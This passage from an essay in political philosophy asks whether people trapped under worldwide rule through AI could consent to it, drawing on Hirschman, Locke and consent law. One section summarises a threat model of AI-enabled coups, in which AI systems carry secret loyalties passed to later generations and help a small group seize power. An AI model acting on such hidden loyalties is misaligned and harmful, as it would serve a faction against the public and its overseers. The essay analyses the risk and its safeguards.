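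The reply adds that protest can work by informing a ruler as well as by threatening him. A ruler doesn't know exactly how much his people can bear, and some rulers set up councils partly to find out how much farmers could afford to pay. Even a ruler who only wants taxes has a reason not to ruin his people, because he wants to tax them again next year. The first signs of unrest may lead such a ruler to ease his demands long before anyone can overthrow him.

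On this view, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. They respond worst in between, when the people who complain most can leave but everyone else finds it too hard. The Nigerian railways fit this pattern quite well. This view also implies that making it slightly easier to leave can reduce people's influence, if enough of them leave to break up the protest but too few to make the government respond.

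Pfaff and Kim seem to have found the opposite in East Germany, where protest was strongest when emigration was moderate. But they counted protests, and the reply is about whether governments change course. Gehlbach makes the same distinction when he compares their finding with Leonard Schoppa's study of Japan. Schoppa argued that reform was most likely when exit was either small or large.

If the reply is right, a world without exit might give Ruth more influence than she would have in an ordinary country that was merely hard to leave. This is partly right, since closed exits do give people a shared problem. But the argument assumes that people risk only a little by speaking up, and that the ruler wants something from them, such as votes or next year's taxes. It is also much weaker if the ruler can learn what people think without being told. A government whose AI systems read everyone's messages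 would know that the price of water was causing trouble before anyone marched, and might then lower the price or arrest the organisers.

Hirschman's own experience is a reason not to assume that trapped people will find a voice. *Can refugee speak* (Heins, 2020) quotes a 1974 preface in which he wrote that most young Jews emigrated in the years after Hitler took power, leaving a severely weakened community behind. He still felt some guilt about having left, although he thought that effective voice was by then impossible, whether one left or stayed. The Nazi government could take anything it wanted from German Jews by force, and their difficulty in leaving gave them no influence over it.

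The models also simplify people. Gehlbach's citizens are all identical and know exactly what their ruler wants, so nobody in his model ever leaves. He admits that it therefore can't explain why East Germany expelled its critics, or how people could learn from a wave of departures that their government was weak. Neither model covers the possibility that people enjoy speaking up. In his book Hirschman had treated voice as a cost too, but in a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he discusses situations in which the cost turns into a benefit. People who march partly for the sake of marching will do so even when they expect only a small concession, so a population with no exit may speak up more than the table suggests, though its ruler may not listen.

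### Influence without consent

Suppose Ruth's rulers still need people to work, and her neighbours organise a month of strikes that wins lower taxes and an end to night-time searches. Ruth now has more influence than Hume's peasant had. But she still hasn't consented to their rule, just as a prisoner who gets better food by going on hunger strike hasn't agreed to be in prison.

The same is true of the influence that comes from exit. A government that cuts taxes because the rich might leave has responded to a threat, which doesn't give it a right to rule. This is easy to miss because, in an ordinary country, exit both makes rulers behave better and gives people a way to refuse their authority. In Ruth's world, strikes and protests could replace some of the pressure on rulers, but they wouldn't turn her staying into a choice.

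Bargaining could lead to real consent if the two sides met, as the East Germans did in December 1989, and one made a proposal that the other was free to refuse. An agreement to accept the rulers' authority might then bind the people who made it. By Locke's reasoning, it wouldn't bind Ruth unless she had authorised someone in the talks to speak for her.

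## How could AI leave people with nowhere else to go?

Nobody rules the whole world through AI as of December 2026, but a situation like Ruth's could come about in several ways. One power could become so strong that no other state could shelter anyone from it. AI surveillance could make it nearly impossible to flee or hide. AI could become the only way to reach work, money, courts and welfare. Or rulers could stop needing people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they would lose little if people refused to cooperate.

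An unmatched power and close surveillance remove the places a person could go. If everything runs through AI, she may still have places to go but be unable to live in them without the system. Rulers who don't need their people can leave the border open, because people leaving would no longer hurt them.

### One country outgrows the rest

A country is a refuge only if it can refuse to hand people back. Hume's settlers found empty land, but their old prince could still reach them there. People who fled to a state too weak to protect them would be in much the same position.

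The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage big enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. War is the obvious way to get one. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, considers whether a country could get one just by growing faster than everyone else.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If they all grow at the same rate, a country eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich. Forethought thinks this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Bigger economies would grow faster than small ones. (Most economists, the essay notes, don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.)

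In the simplest version, countries don't trade or copy each other, and a country's output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts at 60 and another at 40. When the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached 60. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller is at 100, and when the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118. In this invented example, the larger bloc's share of output rises from 60% to 98%, even though both blocs follow the same growth rule.

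Trade weakens the argument, because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought also thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share to about 70%, if it affected that share the way the industrial revolution affected Britain's.

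Forethought gives more weight to the possibility that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. To keep other countries from doing the same, the leader would have to guard its discoveries and stop its own companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader in AI could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort.

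In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could get in. Even a small nation with a long enough head start might then outgrow the others. This is plausible for secrets held in a data centre, but less so for products, since a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart.

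A country with 98% of world output could still leave its neighbours alone, and they could go on admitting people like Ruth. It would become a power that no one can leave only if its rulers wanted that and nobody at home could stop them.

### A few people take over the leading country

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people.

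The loyalty might be open, as when a head of state insists that military robots obey him, or it might be secret. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until some of them were running the armed forces. A few executives or officials might instead keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the others from intervening.

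If this happened in the country that led in AI, its new rulers could block the sales that let other countries catch up, and eventually extend their control to the rest of the world. They might also stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems pursuing the rulers' goals far into the future.

The argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Forethought said in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. The argument also depends on governments and armies relying on such AI, or on a few people having it to themselves. Forethought thinks precautions could make the risk very low. Outsiders could audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, armies could buy from several suppliers, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

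*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that anyone could keep the best AI to themselves for long. It argues that new abilities have always spread quickly to rival developers and can be expected to reach freely downloadable models too. But it adds that as these abilities spread, fewer people would be needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. The spread of AI could therefore make a permanent world ruler less likely while making an attempted coup somewhat easier.

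Locke's emigrants could also settle in empty places, and the only large ones left are in space. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the solar system's resources would dominate economically. It thinks such control is more likely to make an existing lead permanent than to create one. If one power had already claimed everything beyond the Earth, emigrants would have no room to start a new commonwealth there either.

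### Surveillance finds people who flee or hide

A power that claimed to rule everywhere might still miss some people. The Nambikuara families in Hirschman's essay left a bad chief by walking away. To stop people escaping this way, a government has to notice that they have gone and then find them.

Governments already collect plenty of information that could help, but they have needed staff to look through it. Forethought's report on coups notes that governments often don't use some of their legal powers because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would make those powers much easier to use. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers. At the upper end, a government could assign a separate AI watcher to nearly everyone on Earth.

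People in a hidden village would then find it hard to do ordinary things without being noticed. They would need to buy seed and see a dentist, and their generator would show up as a warm spot in a satellite image. Each of these signs means little alone, but an AI system could compare them with the records of everyone who had recently gone missing. People planning to escape also give themselves away, perhaps by selling their furniture or asking about roads near the border, so the police could stop them before they left.

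*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government. This argument about protest also applies to escape, since finding a secret village isn't very different from finding a secret meeting. The paper also notes that members of the security forces can refuse orders. A human guard may let a family cross the border at night, but an automated one would do so only if somebody had designed it to.

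Surveillance makes a ban on leaving much easier to enforce, so it could trap people in a single country even while many other states remained independent. But if people are free to leave and another country will take them, it hardly matters that the government knows they are going.

People in hiding might have AI too, and could use it to disguise their purchases or plan a safer route. It isn't clear who would gain more. The government would probably have better systems and far more data, and a single mistake could be enough to reveal where someone is hiding.

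### Nobody can live without AI

People can come to depend on AI without anyone ordering them to use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how ordinary social pressure could cause this. The more people use AI to work, talk and follow the news, the more a person loses by doing without it. Eventually, some parts of life may be accessible only through AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the courts. The law itself could become one of them, because rules that AI systems draft and interpret might grow too complicated for anyone to follow unaided.

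Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, contrasts AI with the early internet. Nobody owned the internet's basic protocols, so people who disliked one service could leave and build another. The most powerful AI systems need huge private datasets and specialised computers, which few organisations have. Komaitis thinks AI's place in everyday systems is making it increasingly impractical to disengage. He points out that software already influences decisions about hiring, lending, policing and welfare.

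These examples involve two kinds of dependence. Ruth could decline to use an AI assistant, as some people decline to own a smartphone. But she could avoid having an AI system judge her loan application only by not applying. If the only bank in town used such a system, she could depend on AI for a mortgage even if she owned no electronic devices. Accepting a service's terms may or may not amount to consenting to anything more.

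AI could leave people with nowhere else to go even without a world government. If every country's banks, employers and courts worked through AI, anyone who moved abroad would find the same arrangements there. A world government, on the other hand, might leave room for cash, paper forms and human judges, so that people could live without AI even though they had no other country to move to.

Komaitis goes too far when he puts the chance that AI will help democracy on balance at "effectively zero". He mentions open-source models, models that run on a person's own computer and systems whose settings users can change, though he regards them as exceptions. The comparison with lawyers is also less gloomy than it seems, because people who need a lawyer don't have to depend on any particular one. There are many lawyers, and they owe duties to their clients. Needing AI in general would likewise leave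 people much freer than needing one company's AI.

### Rulers stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about a slower change that requires no coup or revolt by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can easily overlook how much they gain from being needed, because they have always been needed.

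In this argument, companies replace workers with AI because competitors who do so have lower costs, and governments automate to keep up with other governments. As AI produces more of a country's wealth, it provides more of the tax revenue, so the state has less reason to educate people or keep them productive. Automated police and soldiers make the state less dependent on human ones, who might disobey or let somebody overthrow it. Elections may continue, but a government that ignored the voters would lose much less than it would now.

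Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice this and try to stop it, the usual remedies can make things worse. For instance, if the state taxes AI companies and shares out the money, people will depend for their income on a state that no longer needs them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. They think governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power. Countries that live on oil or minerals already depend less on their people for money, and many treat their citizens badly.

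But Drago and Laine also report that outcomes in these countries varied widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned roughly the same amount per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, which had strong democratic institutions, put its oil money into a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen.

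Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers of oil states choose policies according to what threatens their hold on power. If so, a ruler may build hospitals because he fears an uprising. AI policing could remove that fear, and he might then stop providing them. This is why it would be so dangerous if rulers neither needed people's money nor feared them. No oil state has reached that point, since even the richest needs human guards.

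Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, but Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenge the view that resources make countries less democratic. Norway's experience suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. By analogy, democracies might cope with AI wealth much better than autocracies.

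People who want to leave face the danger that their departure would no longer matter to anyone. As in the bargaining model of the previous section, a ruler who doesn't need his people can let them go without offering them anything to stay. If AI can do their jobs, he also has little to fear from a strike.

Other countries might also become less willing to admit foreigners. Many admit them because employers want workers, and would have less reason to if AI did the work.

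### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out conflict. In all its feedback loops, each loss of influence causes another. In real societies, Jedlička says, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology has arrived. A government that closed its last unemployment office with human staff would probably lose votes over it at the next election.

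This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that people will have less power to resist. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may object, but expect their objections to have less effect as the economy and the police depend less on people. Voters therefore have a far better chance of resisting successfully if they act while the state still needs them.

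*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives other reasons to doubt the scenario. Its rough guess is that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they arose, and that handing decisions to AI might be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent and well-designed AI could do better. That could be true, and Ruth might live very comfortably as a result, but she would have no way to stop the AI if it began to govern badly.

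*The Intelligence Curse* also raises doubts about world domination. Drago and Laine expect AI to improve gradually, with robotics limiting its effects on the physical world, so they think several powers sharing control is more likely than one power holding it all. Ruth might then have other countries to go to, though all of them might have stopped needing people.

The table shows what Ruth could still do if only one of these changes took place.

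| Change | Move out of reach | Hide | Live without AI | Gain something by refusing to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One power outmatches every state | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, if it needs workers |
| Surveillance detects flight and hiding | Only if leaving is legal | No | Perhaps | Yes, but the police can find organisers more easily |
| Work, money and courts run only through AI | Only if another country works differently | Perhaps | No | Yes |
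| Rulers don't need people | Only if another country admits her | Perhaps | Perhaps | Hardly anything |

### How far things had gone by late 2026

In December 2026 no company had a monopoly on advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered leading models, and people could also download models and run them on their own machines. A downloaded copy keeps working even if its maker changes the terms or closes down.

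Some capable models can also run on home computers. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes a laptop chip that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in May, for machines going on sale that autumn. The chip can run a model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Stanger calls such a model close to the frontier, but she warns that an AI agent on a person's own laptop may still work under permissions that the seller wrote and can change.

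A lasting monopoly looks unlikely for now because several developers compete and capable models can be downloaded. But the public doesn't always get the best models. In April 2026, according to Stanger, Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 chosen partners instead of releasing it publicly. Forethought warns that if AI begins to speed up its own development, delaying a release by a few months could create an enormous gap in ability between released and unreleased models.

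AI assistants were also becoming harder to leave. Stanger points out that people can't take their accumulated context to a competitor. An assistant becomes more useful to a person as it learns her work, habits and preferences over many months. She can still switch, but she loses all of that if she does. Stanger wants users to be able to take this information with them, as they can keep a phone number when they change networks.

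The American government was also gaining control over who could use the most advanced models. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to these models. According to Stanger, officials sent the detailed framework to a handful of companies in August and do not plan to publish it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. So although the early-access arrangement was voluntary, the government had a way to stop a company from offering a model.

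Public oversight of AI companies can protect people, and Forethought recommends more of it to prevent coups. But it wants several institutions to share that oversight and many people to have access to the best AI. A secret framework run by a few officials does less to prevent the concentration of power that Forethought fears.

The state's need for people is harder to judge. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their corporate customers rose towards those oil shares, they would take it as a sign that governments were coming to depend less on their citizens. The 2022 figure predates most of the growth in AI, so it is only a starting point.

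### Countries that cannot leave

Whole countries could also be unable to leave. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world's output. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of being excluded next might keep people from joining the first bloc, though a shared ideology or binding promises could hold it together. Countries in the position of the 49 would keep their flags and borders, but they might be unable to protect a refugee whom the bloc wanted back.

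A country could also become dependent by using another country's AI. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build robots and other new products. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several companies competed to supply the AI, German companies might keep most of the gains. Germany would also have some power, because the AI companies would need the factories on its soil. Similarly, the United States can't easily make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML.

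The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a real example of dependence on foreign AI. Any foreign business or ministry that relied on either model lost access to it because of a decision in Washington that its own government could not overrule. The interruption lasted only 19 days, and customers could turn to other companies' models. So it shows that one government could cut off a service used in other countries, but not that any country was unable to manage without it.

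A government worried about this could keep a downloaded model in reserve, as a hospital keeps a generator. The model might be somewhat out of date, which would be fine for a tax office but perhaps not for defending the country against a power with the latest systems.

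## Is using an AI service consent to be ruled through it?

Using an AI service may look like much better evidence of consent than residence, because most people never chose the country they live in, while nearly everyone who uses a chatbot decided at some point to open it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports a similar number of monthly users for its AI app. The two figures can't be added together, because they cover different periods and many people use both services. But each is larger than the population of any country except India and China.

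Hardly any law requires people to use an AI service. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that ChatGPT has gained users on every continent since July 2023, with the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia. All these people managed without it before its release in late 2022.

A defender of consent can therefore argue that a company offered people something useful, and that they accepted its terms and kept using it although they could have stopped at any time. Locke thought that a traveller submitted to a government merely by using the highway, without expressly agreeing to anything. If AI systems came to run more and more of life because people kept adopting them, rule through AI might be the first government that most of its subjects had expressly agreed to.

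Much of this is true. Opening an account, unlike growing up in Kent, is a deliberate act at a definite time. But the argument is wrong about what the user agrees to.

### What a user agrees to

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to translate a letter. She agrees that the provider will translate it and that in return she will pay, look at advertisements or let the provider keep some data. By opening an account, she also accepts the provider's rules for its service, such as a ban on writing computer viruses, and the provider may close her account if she breaks them. The defender of consent must show that she also gave the provider, or a government using its systems, a right to decide matters in the rest of her life, such as whether she may travel, and that she took on a duty to go along with its decisions.

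Agreeing to use an AI service doesn't imply agreeing to be ruled through it. Consent gives a particular right to a particular party, so a man who lets a friend manage his money has not let the friend choose his job. Similarly, a woman can buy bread from a baker and still vote against him for mayor, and he wouldn't become mayor even if everyone in town bought his bread for forty years.

The provider's rules come closer, because they involve limited authority. The company makes the rules, judges whether users have broken them and punishes those who have. Terms of service commonly let the company change the rules on notice and treat continued use as acceptance, which is residence theory on a small scale. On that scale it is fairly reasonable, because the company owns the service, as the party host owns the house, and a user who dislikes the new rules can close her account and be free of them.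 But the rules cover only what she does with the service. She has accepted that the company may close her account over a virus, but not that it may also tell her bank to refuse her a mortgage.

A company could try to claim more authority in its terms. Suppose it announced in an update that anyone still using the translator after 1 March accepted its decisions about where they may live. Most people would click past the update. Puryear thinks it can be enough for consent that people *should* have known what they were agreeing to, but a person can reasonably expect a translator's terms to be about translation.

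Even a user who read the clause and agreed to it might not be bound, since Simmons holds that some agreements cannot bind because of their content. Peonage, a system of forced labour to pay off debts, is a real case from American history of a transaction that grew into control over a person's life. Levinson and Pozen (2026) mention it in *Disconsents*, a study of consent in American law. Employers often created peonage by contract, before courts held that it violated the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude. Making the contract clearer would not have fixed what was wrong with it.

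A company is more likely to gain this kind of power gradually than through a sinister clause. The woman lets an AI system sort her post, and a year later lets it handle her bank account. Then her employer adopts the same company's system, and so does the town office that issues permits. The company can now affect most of what she does. She freely consented to each service she took up, but nobody ever asked her to consent to the company's combined power over her. Similarly, a farmer might sell one field a year to the same neighbour until the neighbour owns everything around his house. Every sale is valid, so the neighbour owns the fields and has a great deal of power over the farmer, but he has no right to give the farmer orders.

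### People who never signed up

Even if using a service authorised its provider to rule, that authority would cover only its users, and OpenAI's 1.2 billion users are about one in seven of the world's people. Locke denied that a father could promise away his son's freedom, and a ChatGPT user has an even weaker claim to promise away a stranger's.

Locke let a majority decide for everyone, but only among people who had each agreed to form a community. The users of an app haven't formed one. They don't meet or vote, and most have never thought of themselves as deciding anything for their neighbours.

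People can only give away rights that they have. A user may let an AI system read her own diary, but if she lets it read her inbox, it will also read messages from her sister, who didn't agree to that. Levinson and Pozen point out that lawyers no longer presume a deal is good for society when it burdens people who didn't consent to it, and that legislators often restrict such deals for this reason.

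Governments also use AI on people who are neither users nor residents. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) mentions immigration screening tools that have rejected applicants based on obscure risk models, without giving them a real chance to understand or contest the decision. Even if many citizens of the screening country enjoy using chatbots, that gives no one a right over an applicant who neither lives there nor uses the system.

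### A subscriber, an employee and a claimant

According to Simmons, silence counts as consent only if someone clearly asks for consent and people can object easily and safely. How well an AI user's situation meets these conditions depends on how they came to use the service.

OpenAI reported over 50 million ChatGPT subscribers at a time when it had more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose the company tells one subscriber that new terms will apply from 1 March and that she can cancel before then. She reads the message and does nothing. She knows she has a choice and when she must make it, and she could object in a few clicks. Cancelling would be a minor inconvenience, since she would lose a useful tool and have to teach another one her habits. Her silence is therefore consent to the new terms.

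Switching can be harder if she reaches her assistant through another service she depends on. Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then began charging them fees. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier conditions for up to three years while it investigates. If she uses assistants only in WhatsApp, Meta could take away her choice of them. But she could still open a rival's own app, so she is far from trapped.

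Suppose a manager in an insurer's claims department announces that from Monday everyone will write reports with an AI assistant, and asks whether there are any questions. He may not be asking for consent at all. If he is, whether an employee can safely object depends on whether she can afford to lose the job. Either way, she is dealing with her employer, who may choose the software just like any other office equipment. She has made no agreement with the AI company, except perhaps by accepting terms on a login page. OpenAI's figures on regional growth count adults as active if they have sent a message in the previous seven days, which doesn't distinguish people who wanted to send the message from people whose boss told them to.

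A man applies for disability benefit, and an AI system scores his application. The agency mentions somewhere on the form that it may automate its decisions. He can object only by not claiming, and then he can't pay his rent. Chung and Schiff raise this kind of case against Thomas Hobbes, who took continued obedience as a sign that people accept their ruler. They argue that nobody can tell acceptance from submission when refusing means going without necessities.

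Calling the claimant a user is also odd, because the agency is the one using the system, to assess him. The agency could improve matters by letting him choose a human assessor without waiting longer or getting less money. If he then picked the AI system, he would have consented to that method of assessment, but not to the agency's authority over his benefit, which he would face with either assessor.

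| Person | Is someone clearly asking for consent? | Is it easy to object? | Is it safe to object? | What could silence authorise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Yes, if the notice is clear | Yes | Yes | The provider's new terms |
| Employee | Often not | Perhaps | Only if she can afford to lose the job | At most, her employer's choice of tools |
| Claimant | No | Only by not claiming | No | Nothing |

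Ruth would be a bit like the subscriber when she asked a chatbot for a recipe, and very much like the claimant when she applied for a permit. A single worldwide power that ruled through AI, which is still hypothetical as of December 2026, might use the same system to handle both requests. Her rulers would then be tempted to treat her request for a recipe as evidence that she accepted the permit office's authority.

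### AI that people don't notice

The employee and the claimant have some chance of knowing that AI is involved, but many people use AI without knowing it. Gallup reported in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (January 2025) that in the previous week, 99% of American adults had used at least one of six common kinds of product with AI features, including weather apps, navigation apps and online shops. But 64% didn't realise they were using AI.

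These people can't have consented to anything by using AI. Even Raz's broad definition requires a person to believe that her act changes someone's rights. Edward might say that inattentive people can be responsible for their silence, but his daydreamer was in a meeting where the chairman asked a question aloud. A weather app that uses AI to predict rain doesn't ask anyone anything. (It doesn't rule anyone either, so Gallup's result is evidence of how little people notice, and not of how much AI controls them.)

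Companies can also add AI to something people already use. Google's search engine displays AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its ordinary results. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives them over 2.5 billion monthly users, about two and a half times as many as the Gemini app had reached by August. Most people presumably open the Gemini app because they want to use AI, but many who see an AI Overview were only searching for something else, such as a plumber. The number of AI users is therefore likely to rise fastest where people have the least choice about using AI. If every public office in the world ran on AI, everyone would be counted as a user, and an observer could not tell from the count who had agreed.

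The Pew Research Center asked Americans about control more directly in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (September 2025). About six in ten wanted more control over how AI affects their lives, and more than half thought they had little or no say in whether it did. They could be mistaken, since some of them could surely give up a chatbot or switch off a feature. A person can also want more control over something she has agreed to. But the argument that using AI amounts to consent depends on people being free to stop, and most of those Pew asked didn't feel they had that freedom. Both surveys covered only Americans and are more than a year old, so their results may be out of date.

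### Consent given to a dominant company

European law has had to settle when people can freely consent to a very powerful company's use of their personal data. Personal data is a much smaller matter than political authority, but the difficulty is similar, because it is hard to refuse a company if everyone you know uses its service.

In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. Meta went to court, and in July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21) that a company's dominance doesn't by itself make its users' consent invalid. But dominance is an important consideration because it can limit people's freedom to refuse, and the company has to prove that their consent was valid. Users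 must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need without giving up the service. Meta would therefore have to offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

The words about a fee led to the next dispute, over a choice Meta gave its European users in November 2023. They could let it use their data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription to see no advertisements. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for this under the Digital Markets Act, a law that governs the largest online platforms. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that users should have had a third option, a service that used less of their data but was otherwise equivalent.

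Meta had by then added an option with less personalised advertisements, but users reached it only after a screen that told them they were "all set". Many probably stopped there, according to *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that has complained about Meta's model since 2023. Under threat of further penalties, Meta made small changes in June 2025 and larger ones in January 2026. Before the January version launched, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads under Digital Markets Act* (2025) called it an effective choice. The Commission planned to collect evidence afterwards on how many people chose the new option.

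BEUC thinks that Meta still isn't getting free consent. The "all set" screen has gone, but users must still decide whether to pay before they reach the more important choice about their data. Meta has probably preselected full personalisation for most of them. Those who choose less personalisation have to sit through ad breaks, and BEUC points out that having less data doesn't force Meta to interrupt anyone. This complaint is serious, because a company can discourage refusal by making it unpleasant. BEUC also objects to Meta telling users that their advertisements "will be less related to your interests", but this objection is weak, because that is more or less what they are choosing.

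In March 2026 BEUC was asking the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments on Meta. A joint action by national consumer authorities was still open early that year. Germany's highest civil court had also asked the Court of Justice whether a company misleads people by calling a service free when it makes money from their data.

The Court's ruling is useful for thinking about Ruth because it requires that people can say no and stay on a social network, whether or not they have another one to go to. A worldwide government could meet this standard for some of its powers. For instance, it might ask Ruth whether an AI system could study her genes, and give her equally good medical care if she refused. If she agreed, she would really be consenting to that one thing, even though she had no other country to live in.

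But the government couldn't offer her an equivalent alternative to its authority as a whole. It would have to let people who refused its authority live among its subjects, with the same services and protection, while claiming no right to rule them. Few governments would accept that, and one that did probably couldn't keep order if many people refused.

### Would better consent forms help?

Levinson and Pozen, law professors at New York University and Columbia, doubt that changing the rules about consent is usually enough. They argue that over the past fifty years American law has come to depend more heavily on consent, in areas from employment to criminal procedure, while people have lost confidence in consent. One reason is that the parties to an agreement often differ greatly in power and knowledge. Another is that psychologists and economists have found that people make consistent errors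 when they choose.

They don't claim that consent is generally worse than it used to be. Under the old doctrine of coverture, for example, a married woman lost most of her common-law rights, and the law treated her marrying as agreement to this. The crisis they describe is a loss of faith in consent. They know of no polling that measures it, so they rely on signs of discontent from many areas of law. Their argument is therefore better evidence of how lawyers and the public regard consent than of whether any particular user has given it.

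They conclude that reforms to the consent rules will typically fail to protect vulnerable people unless the surrounding conditions change too. Meta's successive screens partly support this, since BEUC was still dissatisfied after three rounds of changes. But besides a clearer form, the European rules require Meta to offer a different service, which changes people's options.

The man claiming benefit would likewise have a choice if a nearby office had a human assessor. A longer explanation of the AI system in simpler language, with a box to tick, would leave him just as dependent on the money.

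Levinson and Pozen nevertheless regard consent as indispensable, because contracts, relationships and treaties could hardly work without it. So their doubts are a reason for caution about using the subscriber's agreement with her chatbot company to justify a great deal, but not for dismissing the agreement itself.

### Do users owe obedience in return for benefits?

A defender of rule through AI might give up on consent and say that people should obey because they have benefited. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed such a principle in 1955, and John Rawls developed it under the name of fair play. The principle is that when people cooperate under rules that restrict what they do, those who benefit owe it to the others to follow the rules too. If everyone in a village walks round the green so that the grass can grow, a man who enjoys the grass but cuts across it is taking advantage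 of them, even if he never promised to walk round.

He owes this to the other villagers, who have put up with the longer walk, not to the person who painted the sign. The principle of fair play therefore fits a commercial AI service poorly. The subscriber pays for what she gets, and other users haven't given anything up for her sake. She could still wrong them in small ways. If a free service limited everyone to twenty questions an hour so that there was enough capacity for all, it would be unfair of her to open ten accounts. Fair play gives her a reason to keep that rule, but not to let the company run her life.

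Governments fit the principle better, because people do pay taxes and obey laws on the understanding that others will. Robert Nozick objected to the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that nobody can create such debts by handing out benefits that people didn't ask for. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it, playing records and telling stories. Nozick thought that someone who had sometimes enjoyed listening from the window would still not have to give up a day when their turn came. He added that someone who throws books into people's houses can't then demand payment. AI features that appear uninvited on a phone are quite like those books, so someone who reads an AI Overview while looking for a plumber doesn't owe Google anything for it.

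The political philosopher George Klosko replied that Nozick's examples, records and stories, were trivial benefits. People need national defence and public order for any acceptable life. Klosko argued, most fully in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), that people can owe a contribution to goods like these without having sought them. The goods must also be worth the burden they place on each person, and the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly.

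This is more promising for Ruth's rulers than anything in Locke, because it doesn't depend on her being able to leave or refuse. If they kept her safe, and everyone shared the burdens fairly, she could owe something in return.

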